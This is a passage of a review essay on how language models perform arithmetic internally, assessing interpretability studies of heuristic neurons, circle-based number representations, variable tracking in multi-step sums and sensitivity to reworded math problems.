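Nikankin and colleagues found the important components by activation patching, using activity from random problems such as "21 + 17 =". They then tested the circuit by setting everything outside it to its average. Their measure of success is the normalised logit, $\mathrm{NL}$, which is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. From this they calculate the faithfulness of a circuit $c$:

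$$F(c) = \frac{\mathrm{NL}(c) - \mathrm{NL}(\varnothing)}{\mathrm{NL}(M) - \mathrm{NL}(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component set to its average. A circuit that does as well as the intact model scores 1, and the arithmetic circuit averaged 0.96 across the four operations.

The 96 per cent score shows that the circuit provides nearly all of the support for the right answer, but not that the circuit alone gets 96 per cent of the answers right. $\mathrm{NL}(M)$ is 1 for problems that the intact model solves, so if $\mathrm{NL}(\varnothing)$ were 0.5, a circuit with an $\mathrm{NL}$ of 0.98 would have a faithfulness of 0.96. But on any problem where the circuit's $\mathrm{NL}$ is 0.98, some wrong token has a higher logit than the right answer.

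In the middle and late layers, the circuit needed only about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5 per cent) to reach high faithfulness. About 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

To find out what these neurons respond to, Nikankin and colleagues wrote a list of possible rules. Some rules concern ranges, remainders or digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. Others concern two equal numbers or, in division, a small set of possible results. A neuron matched a rule if the rule predicted at least 60 per cent of the problems that the neuron responded to most strongly. For direct heuristics, they also considered which answers the neuron's output favoured. By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

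That figure depends partly on how many rules were on the researchers' list. They drew up the list after looking at the neurons, and remainders alone gave 83 possible patterns for each number or result. A match also shows only that a neuron's activity follows a pattern, so ablation gives stronger evidence.

For each type of rule, such as "the first number is even", the researchers switched off all the matching neurons and retested the model on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, on the problems that fit, and by less on the others. The researchers attribute the limited damage to neurons not always firing when their rule applies and to several rules contributing to the solution of every problem.

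In another test, they used the numbers in each problem and its answer to predict which rules should apply. Switching off the neurons for those rules did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated rules. This held in all four models they studied, including the much larger Llama3-70B.

The ablations show that these neurons matter and that their effects are specific, but not that the model lacks a general procedure. We would expect selective damage if the model used shortcuts, but also if it used a general procedure made of specialised parts. For example, removing the part that handles even numbers would mainly harm performance on problems with even numbers.

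The same mechanism was present through most of the training of Pythia-6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of the model from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. At each stage, the neurons that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Switching off the 25 most relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign of a separate mechanism that the heuristics later replaced.

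However, Pythia-6.9B is poor at arithmetic. At the end of training, it solved only 30 per cent of the additions and 4 per cent of the subtractions in the range the researchers used. They tested the neurons only on problems that the model got right. The result shows how a bag of heuristics develops in a weak model, but a model that became reliable might have developed something else during training.

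### Why the heuristics sometimes fail

Llama3-8B is much better at arithmetic, solving 97 per cent of additions and 84 per cent of multiplications. To explain the remaining errors, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. On the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons gave less total support to the right answer, based on how strongly each neuron fired and how much its output favoured that answer. A shortage of applicable rules did not explain the errors, because these problems had more matching neurons on average.

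The researchers conclude that the model fails mainly because the rules support the right answer too weakly. But the difference was slight, and the comparison covered only 100 problems and left out the support for wrong answers. A model makes an error when a wrong token gets a higher logit than the right one, which can happen even if the right answer has its usual support.

Weak support could also have more than one cause. A neuron for "the first number is even" may fail to fire on 226 because its rule is unreliable even when 226 is encoded well, which fits the shortcut explanation, or because a reliable rule received a poor encoding of 226, which fits the representation explanation. Telling them apart would require replacing the encoding of 226 with a cleaner one and checking whether the neuron then fires.

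### Numbers on circles and numbers as digits

Other researchers describe the same kind of calculation as something much more orderly. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They began with how the models represent a single number $a$, and found that a short list of quantities captures much of it:

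$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

with one cosine and one sine for each value of $T$, which makes nine quantities in all. Each pair gives the number's position on a circle, like the hand of a clock with $T$ hours. On the clock with 10 hours, 7, 17 and 27 all have the same position. The first term, $a$ itself, increases steadily. With a single clock, the combination of steady increase and rotation traces out a helix.

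On this account, models add two numbers by adding their angles. For 7 + 8, the 10-hour clock passes a full turn and stops at 5, while the 100-hour clock stops at 15. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name taken from earlier work on small models that add in the same way. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last token. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 then compute the sum's position on the clocks, and later layers convert it into an answer.

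They tested the representation by patching. In a run with the wrong first number, they replaced the activity at that number with a reconstruction of the correct number from the nine quantities. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they used the actual activity. A reconstruction from nine powers of $a$ raised it by only 3.1. The circles therefore contain much of what the model uses to add, though reconstructions from them did less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5.

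The evidence for the addition step is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models may use the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, but they couldn't isolate this calculation in any model. The helix for the sum also had less effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods a model uses together.

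This account conflicts less with the bag of heuristics than it first appears to. A neuron tuned to one position on the 10-hour clock would respond to results that end in, say, 8, so Nikankin and colleagues' method would classify it as a heuristic for a final digit. A neuron tuned to the 2-hour clock would look like a heuristic for even numbers. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features help with addition, but regard them as only part of a mechanism that also handles the other operations.

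*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) summarises a different finding by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel paths for addition. One estimates the rough size of the result, and the other determines its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first path gives an estimate of around 92, and the second gives a last digit of 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. Neither path could produce the answer alone, but the estimate needs very little precision because the other path supplies the last digit.

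Baeumel and colleagues found evidence that models handle units, tens and hundreds separately, even when they read a three-digit number as one token. In the problem 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of the neurons for the units digit with activity from 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons control only the units digit, the answer should change to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 51 per cent of additions for the units digit, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent.

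The swap avoids the usual problem that patched activity may carry the complete answer, since 573 isn't the answer to either problem. But the neurons may still carry an answer digit that the model has already calculated, so the test is better evidence of how the model stores the result than of how it adds. The groups of neurons are also large: in Llama 3 8B, the digit circuits for addition included about 60 per cent of the neurons in an average layer, compared with the 1.5 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

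Baeumel and colleagues avoided sums with carrying in their main experiments. In a further test, they moved the activity of the units-digit neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries a 1 into the tens, into 347 + 231. If the carried 1 had moved too, the answer should have shifted towards 582, but it shifted mostly towards 572 and much less towards 582. The units-digit neurons therefore don't seem to handle carrying, which connects one column to the next in ordinary addition.

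They also looked at individual neurons in these digit circuits and found many of the same patterns as in the bag of heuristics. For example, a neuron that fired on results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit, and one that fired on even results belonged to the units circuit. They examined only a small selection of neurons, but the findings suggest that some heuristics may be parts of a more organised procedure.

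### Whether pattern detectors can form an algorithm

Column addition depends on memorised facts. A child who adds 47 and 38 has to remember that 7 + 8 is 15. But the method is general, because the facts cover every pair of digits and combine in a fixed way that works whatever the digits are. Finding memorised patterns in a model therefore doesn't settle whether it has an abstract rule. That depends on whether the patterns cover every case and combine to give the right answer for each.

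A transformer can implement an algorithm in this sense. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a model trained to add six-digit numbers accurately and identifies the circuit it used. A general-purpose language model is harder to check because its arithmetic neurons developed alongside everything else it learned.

The best evidence for an organised combination in such a model comes from calendar questions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, calculates 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six places around it. It uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

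A set of 28 neurons in layer 18 performs much of this computation. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while zeroing all the other MLP neurons in that layer lowered it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the answer's position on the circle for that period.

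*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same work by the interpretability company Goodfire, works through 6 + 8 one circle at a time. On the circle with period 2, both numbers are at 0, so their sum is at 0. On the circle with period 5, they are at 1 and 3, so their sum is at 4. On the circle with period 10, they are at 6 and 8, and their sum, 14, wraps around to 4. The larger circles distinguish 14 from 4, 24 and other sums that share these positions.

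Several of these neurons would look like simple heuristics if examined alone. One fires when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and another fires only when two even numbers make an even sum. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two, the model's predictions shifted towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The two neurons help to separate 14 from 13 and 15, which are very close to it on the largest circle.

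Feucht and colleagues also ran the kind of swap that best shows whether a model is applying a rule or copying an answer. They took the part of the model's activity that represents the starting month in "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April". The original answers are April and June. If the model's later layers add whatever numbers they receive, the new answer should be December, two months after October. Swaps made just before the feed-forward part of layer 18 gave the predicted answer more than 95 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

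This is good evidence for a rule that works on variables, since the model couldn't have copied December from either problem. However, the researchers trained a search procedure to find the part of the activity that produces this effect, and the search could have found a way to force the expected answers. They tested it on separate problems, which makes that less likely.

However, when Feucht and colleagues moved the sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. All six periods divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The researchers suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds to answer calendar questions. A mechanism like this can work for any kind of item, whether months or stamps, and still depend on another mechanism for larger numbers.

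Errors on the calendar questions also show that a model can calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B fails on "twenty months after October", for which the sum is 30. Feucht and colleagues moved activity from such failed questions into addition problems, and in 63 per cent of cases the model then gave the right sum. In those cases, the error must come after the addition, when the model converts the sum into a month. Judged by accuracy alone, they would look like failures of arithmetic.

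Goodfire acknowledges a gap in this explanation. To change the model's answers by moving sums around the circles, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, which may have put the model into states it would never reach on its own. The experiments also covered only addition in one model. Multiplication needs more attention heads than addition in Llama3-8B, and these experiments don't show that it has an equally orderly mechanism.

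A model may also have both an algorithm and a set of less reliable heuristics. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that a combination of heuristics described models' behaviour better than the alternatives it considered, but it doesn't rule out exact computation in the same models. When Llama-3.1-8B adds small numbers, its pattern detectors appear to form an algorithm together, so it is misleading to call the group "heuristic", even though the word fits many of the single neurons.

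### The same neurons in equations, word problems and code

The experiments with equations don't show whether a model uses the same neurons when a calculation appears in a word problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared equations, word problems and Python code that required the same calculation, using three Llama models with roughly 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. As in the earlier work, each answer was a single token, and the model had to give it without writing any steps.

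Accuracy depended heavily on the format. On multiplication, the smallest model solved 21 per cent of the problems as equations, 48 per cent as word problems and 73 per cent as code. The largest model solved 75 per cent as equations, 65 per cent as word problems and 97 per cent as code. Changing the format doesn't change a problem's meaning, so the smallest model's 52-point gap between equations and code is a clear example of fragile performance. Equations were not always the easiest format, even though they state the calculation most directly.

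Naganna and colleagues found the important neurons for each of three formats separately, using only problems the model got right, and then took the neurons that appeared in all three sets. The overlap was greatest, relative to the size of the sets, when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. For addition in Llama-3-8B, the three sets shared 784 neurons.

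In one test of these shared neurons, they set the other neurons in the late layers to their average values and left the attention heads and earlier layers intact. With 100 to 500 top neurons per layer, addition and subtraction came close to full faithfulness, while multiplication and division needed more. In a second test, they removed only the shared neurons, and faithfulness fell quickly. Removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The final stage of the calculation therefore depends heavily on the same neurons in all three formats.

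Naganna and colleagues found pairs of numbers that a model handled correctly in one format but not in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, at the last position before the answer. When both runs used the same numbers, this corrected more than 97 per cent of addition and subtraction errors with about 50 neurons per layer, and 80 to 85 per cent of multiplication errors. For division, it corrected about 90 per cent when the activity came from word problems, but the results were less consistent when it came from code.

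The experiment had two controls. One copied activity from the same number of random neurons, and this repaired almost nothing. The other copied the shared neurons' activity from a run with different numbers. Naganna and colleagues describe this mismatched control in their methods but discuss only the matched and random results. The random control shows that the repair depends on which neurons they copied, but it doesn't show what information those neurons carried.

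That information probably included the answer, a usual risk when patching from late layers. The researchers copied activity from layer 16 onwards, and their probe could identify the answer more than half the time from layer 19. Many of the copied neurons would therefore have been active because the successful run had already computed the answer, such as 158, which was also the correct answer for the failed run.

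The way the researchers chose the neurons adds to this problem. They ranked neurons by how much changing their activity altered the answer, so copying the top ones would be expected to alter it too. The 97 per cent repair rate is strong evidence that these neurons are enough to produce the right answer, but weak evidence that the failed run had a sound rule that only needed better input.

The mismatched control would help settle what the neurons carried. If inserting activity from a run on 40 + 30 into a failed run on 25 + 12 made the model answer 70, the neurons would clearly be carrying an answer. A failure to produce 37 would be less informative, because activity from the wrong numbers shouldn't produce the right answer under either explanation.

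Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The evidence for shared neurons is good, but the contrast is less useful than it sounds, because a model's weights don't change between prompts. If the same late neurons produce a right answer in one run and a wrong one in another, their activity has to differ. The cause could be a weakly encoded number, a wrong operation, or an earlier shortcut that works only for code, and the late neurons would look the same in each case.

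Shared neurons would be more informative if they included the ones that combine the two numbers. Any two procedures that end with "158" might share the neurons that raise its logit, even if they calculate it in unrelated ways. The analysis begins at layer 16, before the probe can read the answer, so some of the shared neurons may help calculate it. But the repair test copies early and late neurons together, so it can't show which mattered.

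The neurons' patterns were also only partly consistent across formats. Naganna and colleagues applied Nikankin and colleagues' classification to the shared neurons, allowing each neuron to belong to several families of rules. In Llama-3-8B, an average of 31 per cent of these neurons belonged to exactly the same families in all three formats, with 54 per cent for addition and between 20 and 25 per cent for the other operations. This is well above chance, and partial overlap was much higher. But a neuron that responds to the size of the result in an equation may also respond to something else in a word problem.

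The shared neurons are evidence against the idea that the model has a completely separate mechanism for calculating in each format. They don't show whether trouble with a particular format begins with a shortcut or with a poor representation. In a word problem, the model must also work out which operation to use before it calculates, and that step can fail separately.

A more decisive repair would swap one number at a time, as in the earlier example with 20 stamps. Researchers could make the swap before the layers that add, in a word problem that the model fails but can solve as code. Feucht and colleagues' swap with October has this design, but they used it to find out how the model adds and did not test whether a clean number repairs a failed word problem.

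## Multi-step sums answered without written working

The stamp problem takes two calculations, and the second needs the result of the first. A model that writes out its working can read the first result back from the text, but a model that answers directly has to pass it along internally, so it can fail even if its arithmetic neurons handle each step well. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer such problems directly and found that the order of the equations in the training problems determined which method a model learned.

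A typical problem is to find c given "a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = 4 + b". The arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 22. Here a is 8, b is −5, which becomes 18, and c is 22. Each equation after the first combines a new number with the previous variable.

The main model was a 12-layer GPT-2 trained from scratch. Its training problems had one to five steps, with 25,000 templates for each length of two or more steps. Each template appeared with two different sets of letters, because a model that saw only one set failed on the same problems with new letters. To stop the model from recalling intermediate results, the researchers excluded test problems that began with the same two steps as a training problem.

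### Equations in a fixed order

In the first experiment, the equations always appeared in the order they had to be solved. The model solved 100 per cent of new problems with up to five steps, 99 per cent of those with six and nearly 90 per cent of those with seven. It had seen no six- or seven-step problems in training, so it must have learned a procedure that it could extend to longer problems.

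Lin and colleagues used activation patching to find out what the procedure was, copying activity from a run with altered numbers into the original run. They measured the effect of each patch as

$$\mathrm{PE} = \frac{\mathrm{Logit}_{\text{clean}}(r) - \mathrm{Logit}_{\text{patched}}(r)}{\mathrm{Logit}_{\text{clean}}(r)},$$

where $r$ is the right answer to the original problem. A patch that makes no difference scores zero. When the altered number was the first in the problem, the patches that mattered most formed a diagonal. They lay at the end of the first equation in the early layers, at the end of the second equation a little deeper, and so on to the question.

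The diagonal shows where information travels, and a further test examined what that information is. It used the problem "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d", in which d is 15. Changing the first two equations to "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10" leaves d at 15, while changing them to "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4" makes d equal to 9. When d changed, the patches had a clear effect beyond the second equation. When d stayed at 15, the effect faded from that point on. The later activity therefore seems to depend on the earlier numbers only through the value of d.

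This alone doesn't prove that the model followed the equations, because a model that added up the numbers as they came would also carry a running total. Subtraction provides better evidence, because in "b = 3 − a" the model has to subtract the running total from the new number. On seven-step problems, accuracy varied only slightly with the number of such equations, so the model was applying each operation with the numbers in the correct order.

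Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe this method as a shortcut too, because the variable the model needs always comes from the previous equation, so the model never needs to track the letters. If the last equation in the first example were "c = 4 + a", the right answer would be 12, but a model that always uses the latest result would answer 22.

That is a real limit, but what the model learned is more accurately described as a sound rule for a narrow class of problems than as a shortcut. In these problems, position can stand in for the variable's name, but a model must still work through the equations in sequence. The model did so with new numbers and at new lengths.

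### Equations in a shuffled order

The researchers then trained a model on the same problems with the equations in varying orders. It solved all the two-step problems, 81 to 87 per cent of those with three steps, and 37 to 43 per cent of those with five. These ranges cover tests with the equations in forward, reverse and random order, so the order at test time made little difference.

The model's accuracy depended on whether a variable came after a minus sign. On five-step problems, the model scored 90 to 92 per cent with no subtracted variables, 9 to 20 per cent with one, and 2 or 3 per cent with four.

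Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to chaining, in which the model strings the numbers together with their signs and ignores the letters. If the second equation is "b = a − 3", chaining gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct. The order of the equations doesn't matter, since the terms of a sum can come in any order. If the second equation is "b = 3 − a", the same chain gives 9, but the right answer is 22.

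The model trained on a fixed order computed the steps in sequence, while the model that apparently chained had trained on shuffled orders from the start. Pan and colleagues merge the two models when they summarise the experiment as a shortcut that works on fixed templates and fails when the order becomes random.

### How much chaining explains

Near-zero accuracy is weaker evidence for chaining than it looks. In the example, chaining replaces 3 − a with a − 3, and the two agree when

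$$2(a-3) \equiv 0 \pmod{23},$$

which happens only if a is 3. A model that always chained would therefore be right about once in 23 problems, or 4 per cent of the time, and so would a model that guessed at random. The 2 or 3 per cent in the hardest problems fits either. Counting how often the wrong answers equal the chained total would help to separate them, but the paper reports only accuracy.

The chained total is also not clearly defined. A diagram in the published version by Lin and colleagues gives the new number a plus sign when it is followed by a minus sign and a variable. By that rule, the example comes to 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, not 9. Both answers are wrong, but a hypothesis about a specific shortcut should predict which wrong answer the model gives.

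Even the 12-layer model did something besides chaining. On three-step problems with one subtracted variable, it scored between 73 and 83 per cent, whereas pure chaining would score about 4 per cent. Larger models that had first been trained on ordinary text did much better on the longer problems as well. The table gives their accuracy on five-step problems in random order. Its first row follows from how Lin and colleagues generated the data, with each step after the first having a one in four chance of subtracting a variable.

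| Five-step problems, per cent | No subtracted variable | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of training problems | 32 | 42 | 21 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 12-layer GPT-2, no earlier training | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 24-layer GPT-2, earlier training on text | 100 | 90 | 83 | 35 | 8 |
| Same, with 50,000 templates per length | 100 | 97 | 92 | 70 | 26 |
| Same, with 500,000 five-step templates | 100 | 100 | 95 | 81 | 44 |
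| Qwen2.5-1.5B, earlier training on text | 100 | 89 | 81 | 74 | 61 |

Lin and colleagues take the last column as a sign that more data does not fix the underlying flaw. But only about 100 of the 25,000 five-step templates would have had four subtracted variables, and accuracy in that column rose from 8 to 44 per cent as the number of examples grew, so the models may just learn slowly from rare cases. Rarity cannot explain the 12-layer model's failures, however, because problems with one subtracted variable were the most common kind in its training.

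The patching evidence on shuffled problems comes from the 24-layer model, because the models without earlier training were too inaccurate to analyse. On three-step problems where the variable was added or came before the minus sign, patches mattered only at the numbers and at the output. This supports chaining in the cases where chaining gives the right answer. When the variable came after the minus sign, patches at the variable also mattered, so information about the first number had reached the place in the equation where it was needed. This looks like the beginning of variable tracking. There is no comparable evidence for the model whose accuracy collapsed.

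### Failed variable tracking

Shuffling the equations leaves the arithmetic unchanged, but the model now has to search for the values it needs. To work out "b = 3 − a", it has to find the equation that defines a, which may be anywhere in the problem. Lin and colleagues accept that their model lacks this ability. A model that cannot find the value of a can still add up the numbers, and it will be right whenever no variable is subtracted, so chaining and failed tracking are compatible descriptions of the same result.

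"Failed variable tracking" is the better description of what went wrong, since a 12-layer model could handle "3 − a" when a always came from the preceding equation. But that model and the shuffled-order model were trained separately, so this doesn't show that the shuffled-order model had a sound rule for subtraction and lacked only its input. A direct test would insert a clean encoding of 8 at the letter a in a failed run. If the model then answered 22, and its answers followed other inserted values, the fault would be in the representation. The same question applies to binding errors in larger language models.

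A 12-layer transformer can learn to track variables. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained one on 17-line programs with lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j". The model had to give the value of one variable, which could be up to four assignments away from its number, while other chains of assignments served as distractors. At first it guessed, with about 12 per cent accuracy, and then it reached 56 per cent, largely by answering with the number on the first or second line. Much later in training, its accuracy rose above 99.9 per cent.

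Patching showed that the number moved along the chain of assignments and that particular attention heads made each move. When the answer was on the first line, though, the number often went straight to the output, consistent with the early shortcut. The general mechanism had formed on top of the shortcut and overrode it only when necessary. This is a clear case of a shortcut and an abstract rule in the same model. However, the programs Wu and colleagues used involved no arithmetic and always defined a variable before using it, so they were easier than shuffled sums in both respects.

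A model may also fail on some orders of links because it has too few layers. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) reports that a three-layer transformer reached only 35 to 40 per cent on four-step chains, and argues that such a model can generalise only when the links come in certain orders. This kind of failure would come from limited computation rather than from a shortcut or a damaged representation. The explanation fits Lin and colleagues' results less well, because without earlier training, a 24-layer model was no more accurate than the 12-layer one, and problems in reverse order were only slightly harder than those in forward order.

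### Direct answers from deployed models

Lin and colleagues also tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They used three-step problems whose values stayed between 0 and 22, so the models needed no modular arithmetic, and told them to answer immediately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent with no subtracted variable to about 30 per cent with two. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so the number of steps cannot explain the fall.

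The result also held for word problems, such as "A's number of apples equals 4 plus 14". With the sentences in order, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94 to 28 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 98 to 35. Order had some effect here, because Claude scored only 5 per cent on the hardest problems when the sentences were in reverse order.

These tests were purely behavioural. They show that subtracted variables are hard for the models, as chaining predicts, but they would also be hard for a model that tracked variables unreliably. Lin and colleagues relied on a similar pattern of scores to conclude that deployed models probably use the same shortcut as their GPT-2.

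Later models do better on related problems. In December 2025, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reported tests on nested expressions with five to seven operations that models had to solve without written steps. GPT-4o solved 15 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 53. Many such expressions subtract a whole bracket, which poses the same difficulty as subtracting a variable, though there are no letters to track. The paper does not break down the scores by type of expression, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from handling subtracted brackets better.

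Repeating the problem ten times in the prompt raised Opus 4.5's accuracy to 60 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's to 68. A second copy could help because the model processes it with the whole problem already in context. But Opus 4.5 improved almost as much when the problem was followed by the numbers 1 to 100, so its gain may come from having more token positions at which to compute. Neither method helped GPT-4o.

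By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could answer some questions that need four or five steps without writing any of them, according to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*. In one question, the model had to identify the grain sake is made from and then name a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters. Astra was right in all 20 attempts, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The test was informal, and most of its 24 prompts were about facts rather than sums. It still shows that the limits Lin and colleagues found in 2024 models are not fixed limits on answering without written steps.

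### What written steps change

Written steps remove most of the difficulty, even for small models. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3", in which the first equation adds or subtracts a variable that the second defines. With written steps, eight of the models scored above 99.9 per cent and the other scored 93. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.8 per cent when it answered directly and 99.5 when it wrote only the value of B before the answer.

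Linear probes and patching both suggest that the models did the calculation while writing. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe could read the value of B 50.5 per cent of the time and the value of A 17.9 per cent. Once it was writing, probes could read both every time. In the patching experiments, changing the activity at the written steps often altered the final answer, while changing it at the original problem had little effect. To produce the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", the model used the "B = 5" it had just written instead of recalculating 2 + 3.

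When a problem gives its steps in an awkward order, writing out the working therefore lets the model produce each value just before it needs it. The problem becomes much like the fixed-order ones that Lin and colleagues' first model could solve. However, Kudo and colleagues gave each model three worked examples in the same format, so the models didn't have to find a suitable order themselves.

The order of the steps matters much less once the working is complete. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) shuffled the steps in chains of thought that Llama-3.2-1B had written for GSM8K problems it solved correctly. The model still gave the right answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the individual tokens were shuffled. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found that larger reasoning models lost almost no accuracy when the lines of their working were reordered. A model can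 evidently pick the answer out of finished working without following the steps again, so a correct final answer is poor evidence of how the model uses those steps.

Writing out steps also works only up to a certain problem size. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on arithmetic modulo 23 in networks of up to 128 variables in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*. They trained all the models on networks of at most 32 variables, and counted a problem as solved only if every value was right. Models that answered directly failed on all but small networks. Models that wrote out their steps were almost perfect up to 32 variables, but their accuracy fell quickly beyond about 40.

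A third design applied the same block of layers repeatedly, with more passes for deeper problems. During training, Altabaa and colleagues checked the internal values after every pass by minimising

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{Depth}(x_i)\le t\}\;\ell\big(W E_i^{(t)},\,\mathrm{Value}(x_i)\big).$$

Here $E_i^{(t)}$ is the model's encoding of variable $x_i$ after pass $t$, $W$ reads a value from it, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong value. The condition on depth means that a wrong value is penalized only after enough passes to compute the right one. Between passes, the model replaced each encoding with a standard one for the value it had read, which removed accumulated noise. With some additional training in correcting its own errors, this design remained almost perfect up to 128 variables.

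Without the standard encodings, accuracy slowly declined as the networks grew, even though the model had learned from the same step-by-step checks. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the decline to encodings that drift a little further from their trained form with each pass. The representation explanation predicts this kind of failure, in which a workable procedure receives values in a form it can no longer use. But the two versions were trained separately, so the standard encodings may have helped the model learn a better procedure as well as apply it.

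## Changed names and number formats

Small models can get a problem wrong after a change as slight as a new name or "5 dollars" in place of "$5", even when they have room to write out the working. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) paired 677 problems from the GSM8K test set with variants that had the same meaning. They replaced the characters' names in 341 variants and reformatted the numbers in the other 336, for instance turning "60%" into "60 percent". The values stayed the same, so harder arithmetic can't explain errors on the variants, as it might in GSM-Symbolic.

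They gave both versions to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and told them to solve the problem and put the answer after a marker. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling could not change an answer. A pair counted as a flip if the model got the original right and the variant wrong.

| Model | Flips, all pairs (%) | New names (%) | New number formats (%) | Failures corrected by patching | Best result from a lasting repair (%) |
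|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1 | 27.3 | 63.1 | 3 of 60 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5 | 23.5 | 43.8 | 43 of 60 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 0 of 60 | 7.2 |

### Flips in the other direction

The flip rate doesn't count problems that a model gets wrong in the original and right in the variant. If 15 problems in 100 go from right to wrong and 12 go from wrong to right, the flip rate is 15 per cent but accuracy falls by only 3 points. Such a model is erratic, but the new wording has hardly made it worse. Han and colleagues don't report how many problems went from wrong to right.

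In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared each model's result on the original wording of 989 GSM8K problems with its most common result across several full paraphrases. For Llama-3-8B, the two results differed on 13.7 per cent of problems and accuracy fell by 3.3 points, which means that about 8.5 per cent of problems went from right to wrong and 5.2 per cent from wrong to right. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures are about 4.2 and 2.0 per cent. Roughly a third of the changes were therefore improvements. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorised test questions cannot explain why a model fails the original wording but solves a paraphrase.

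The flip rates in the table are also surprisingly high. Han and colleagues divided by all pairs, including those where the model got the original wrong, so a flip rate cannot exceed the model's accuracy on the originals. Mistral's flip rate for number formats was 63.1 per cent, so it must have solved at least that share of the 336 originals. Han and colleagues don't report its accuracy on them, but Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measured 59.6 per cent on GSM8K for a slightly later version of Mistral. Unless the 336 problems were much easier than average, Mistral must have failed nearly every problem it had originally solved when "$5" became "5 dollars".

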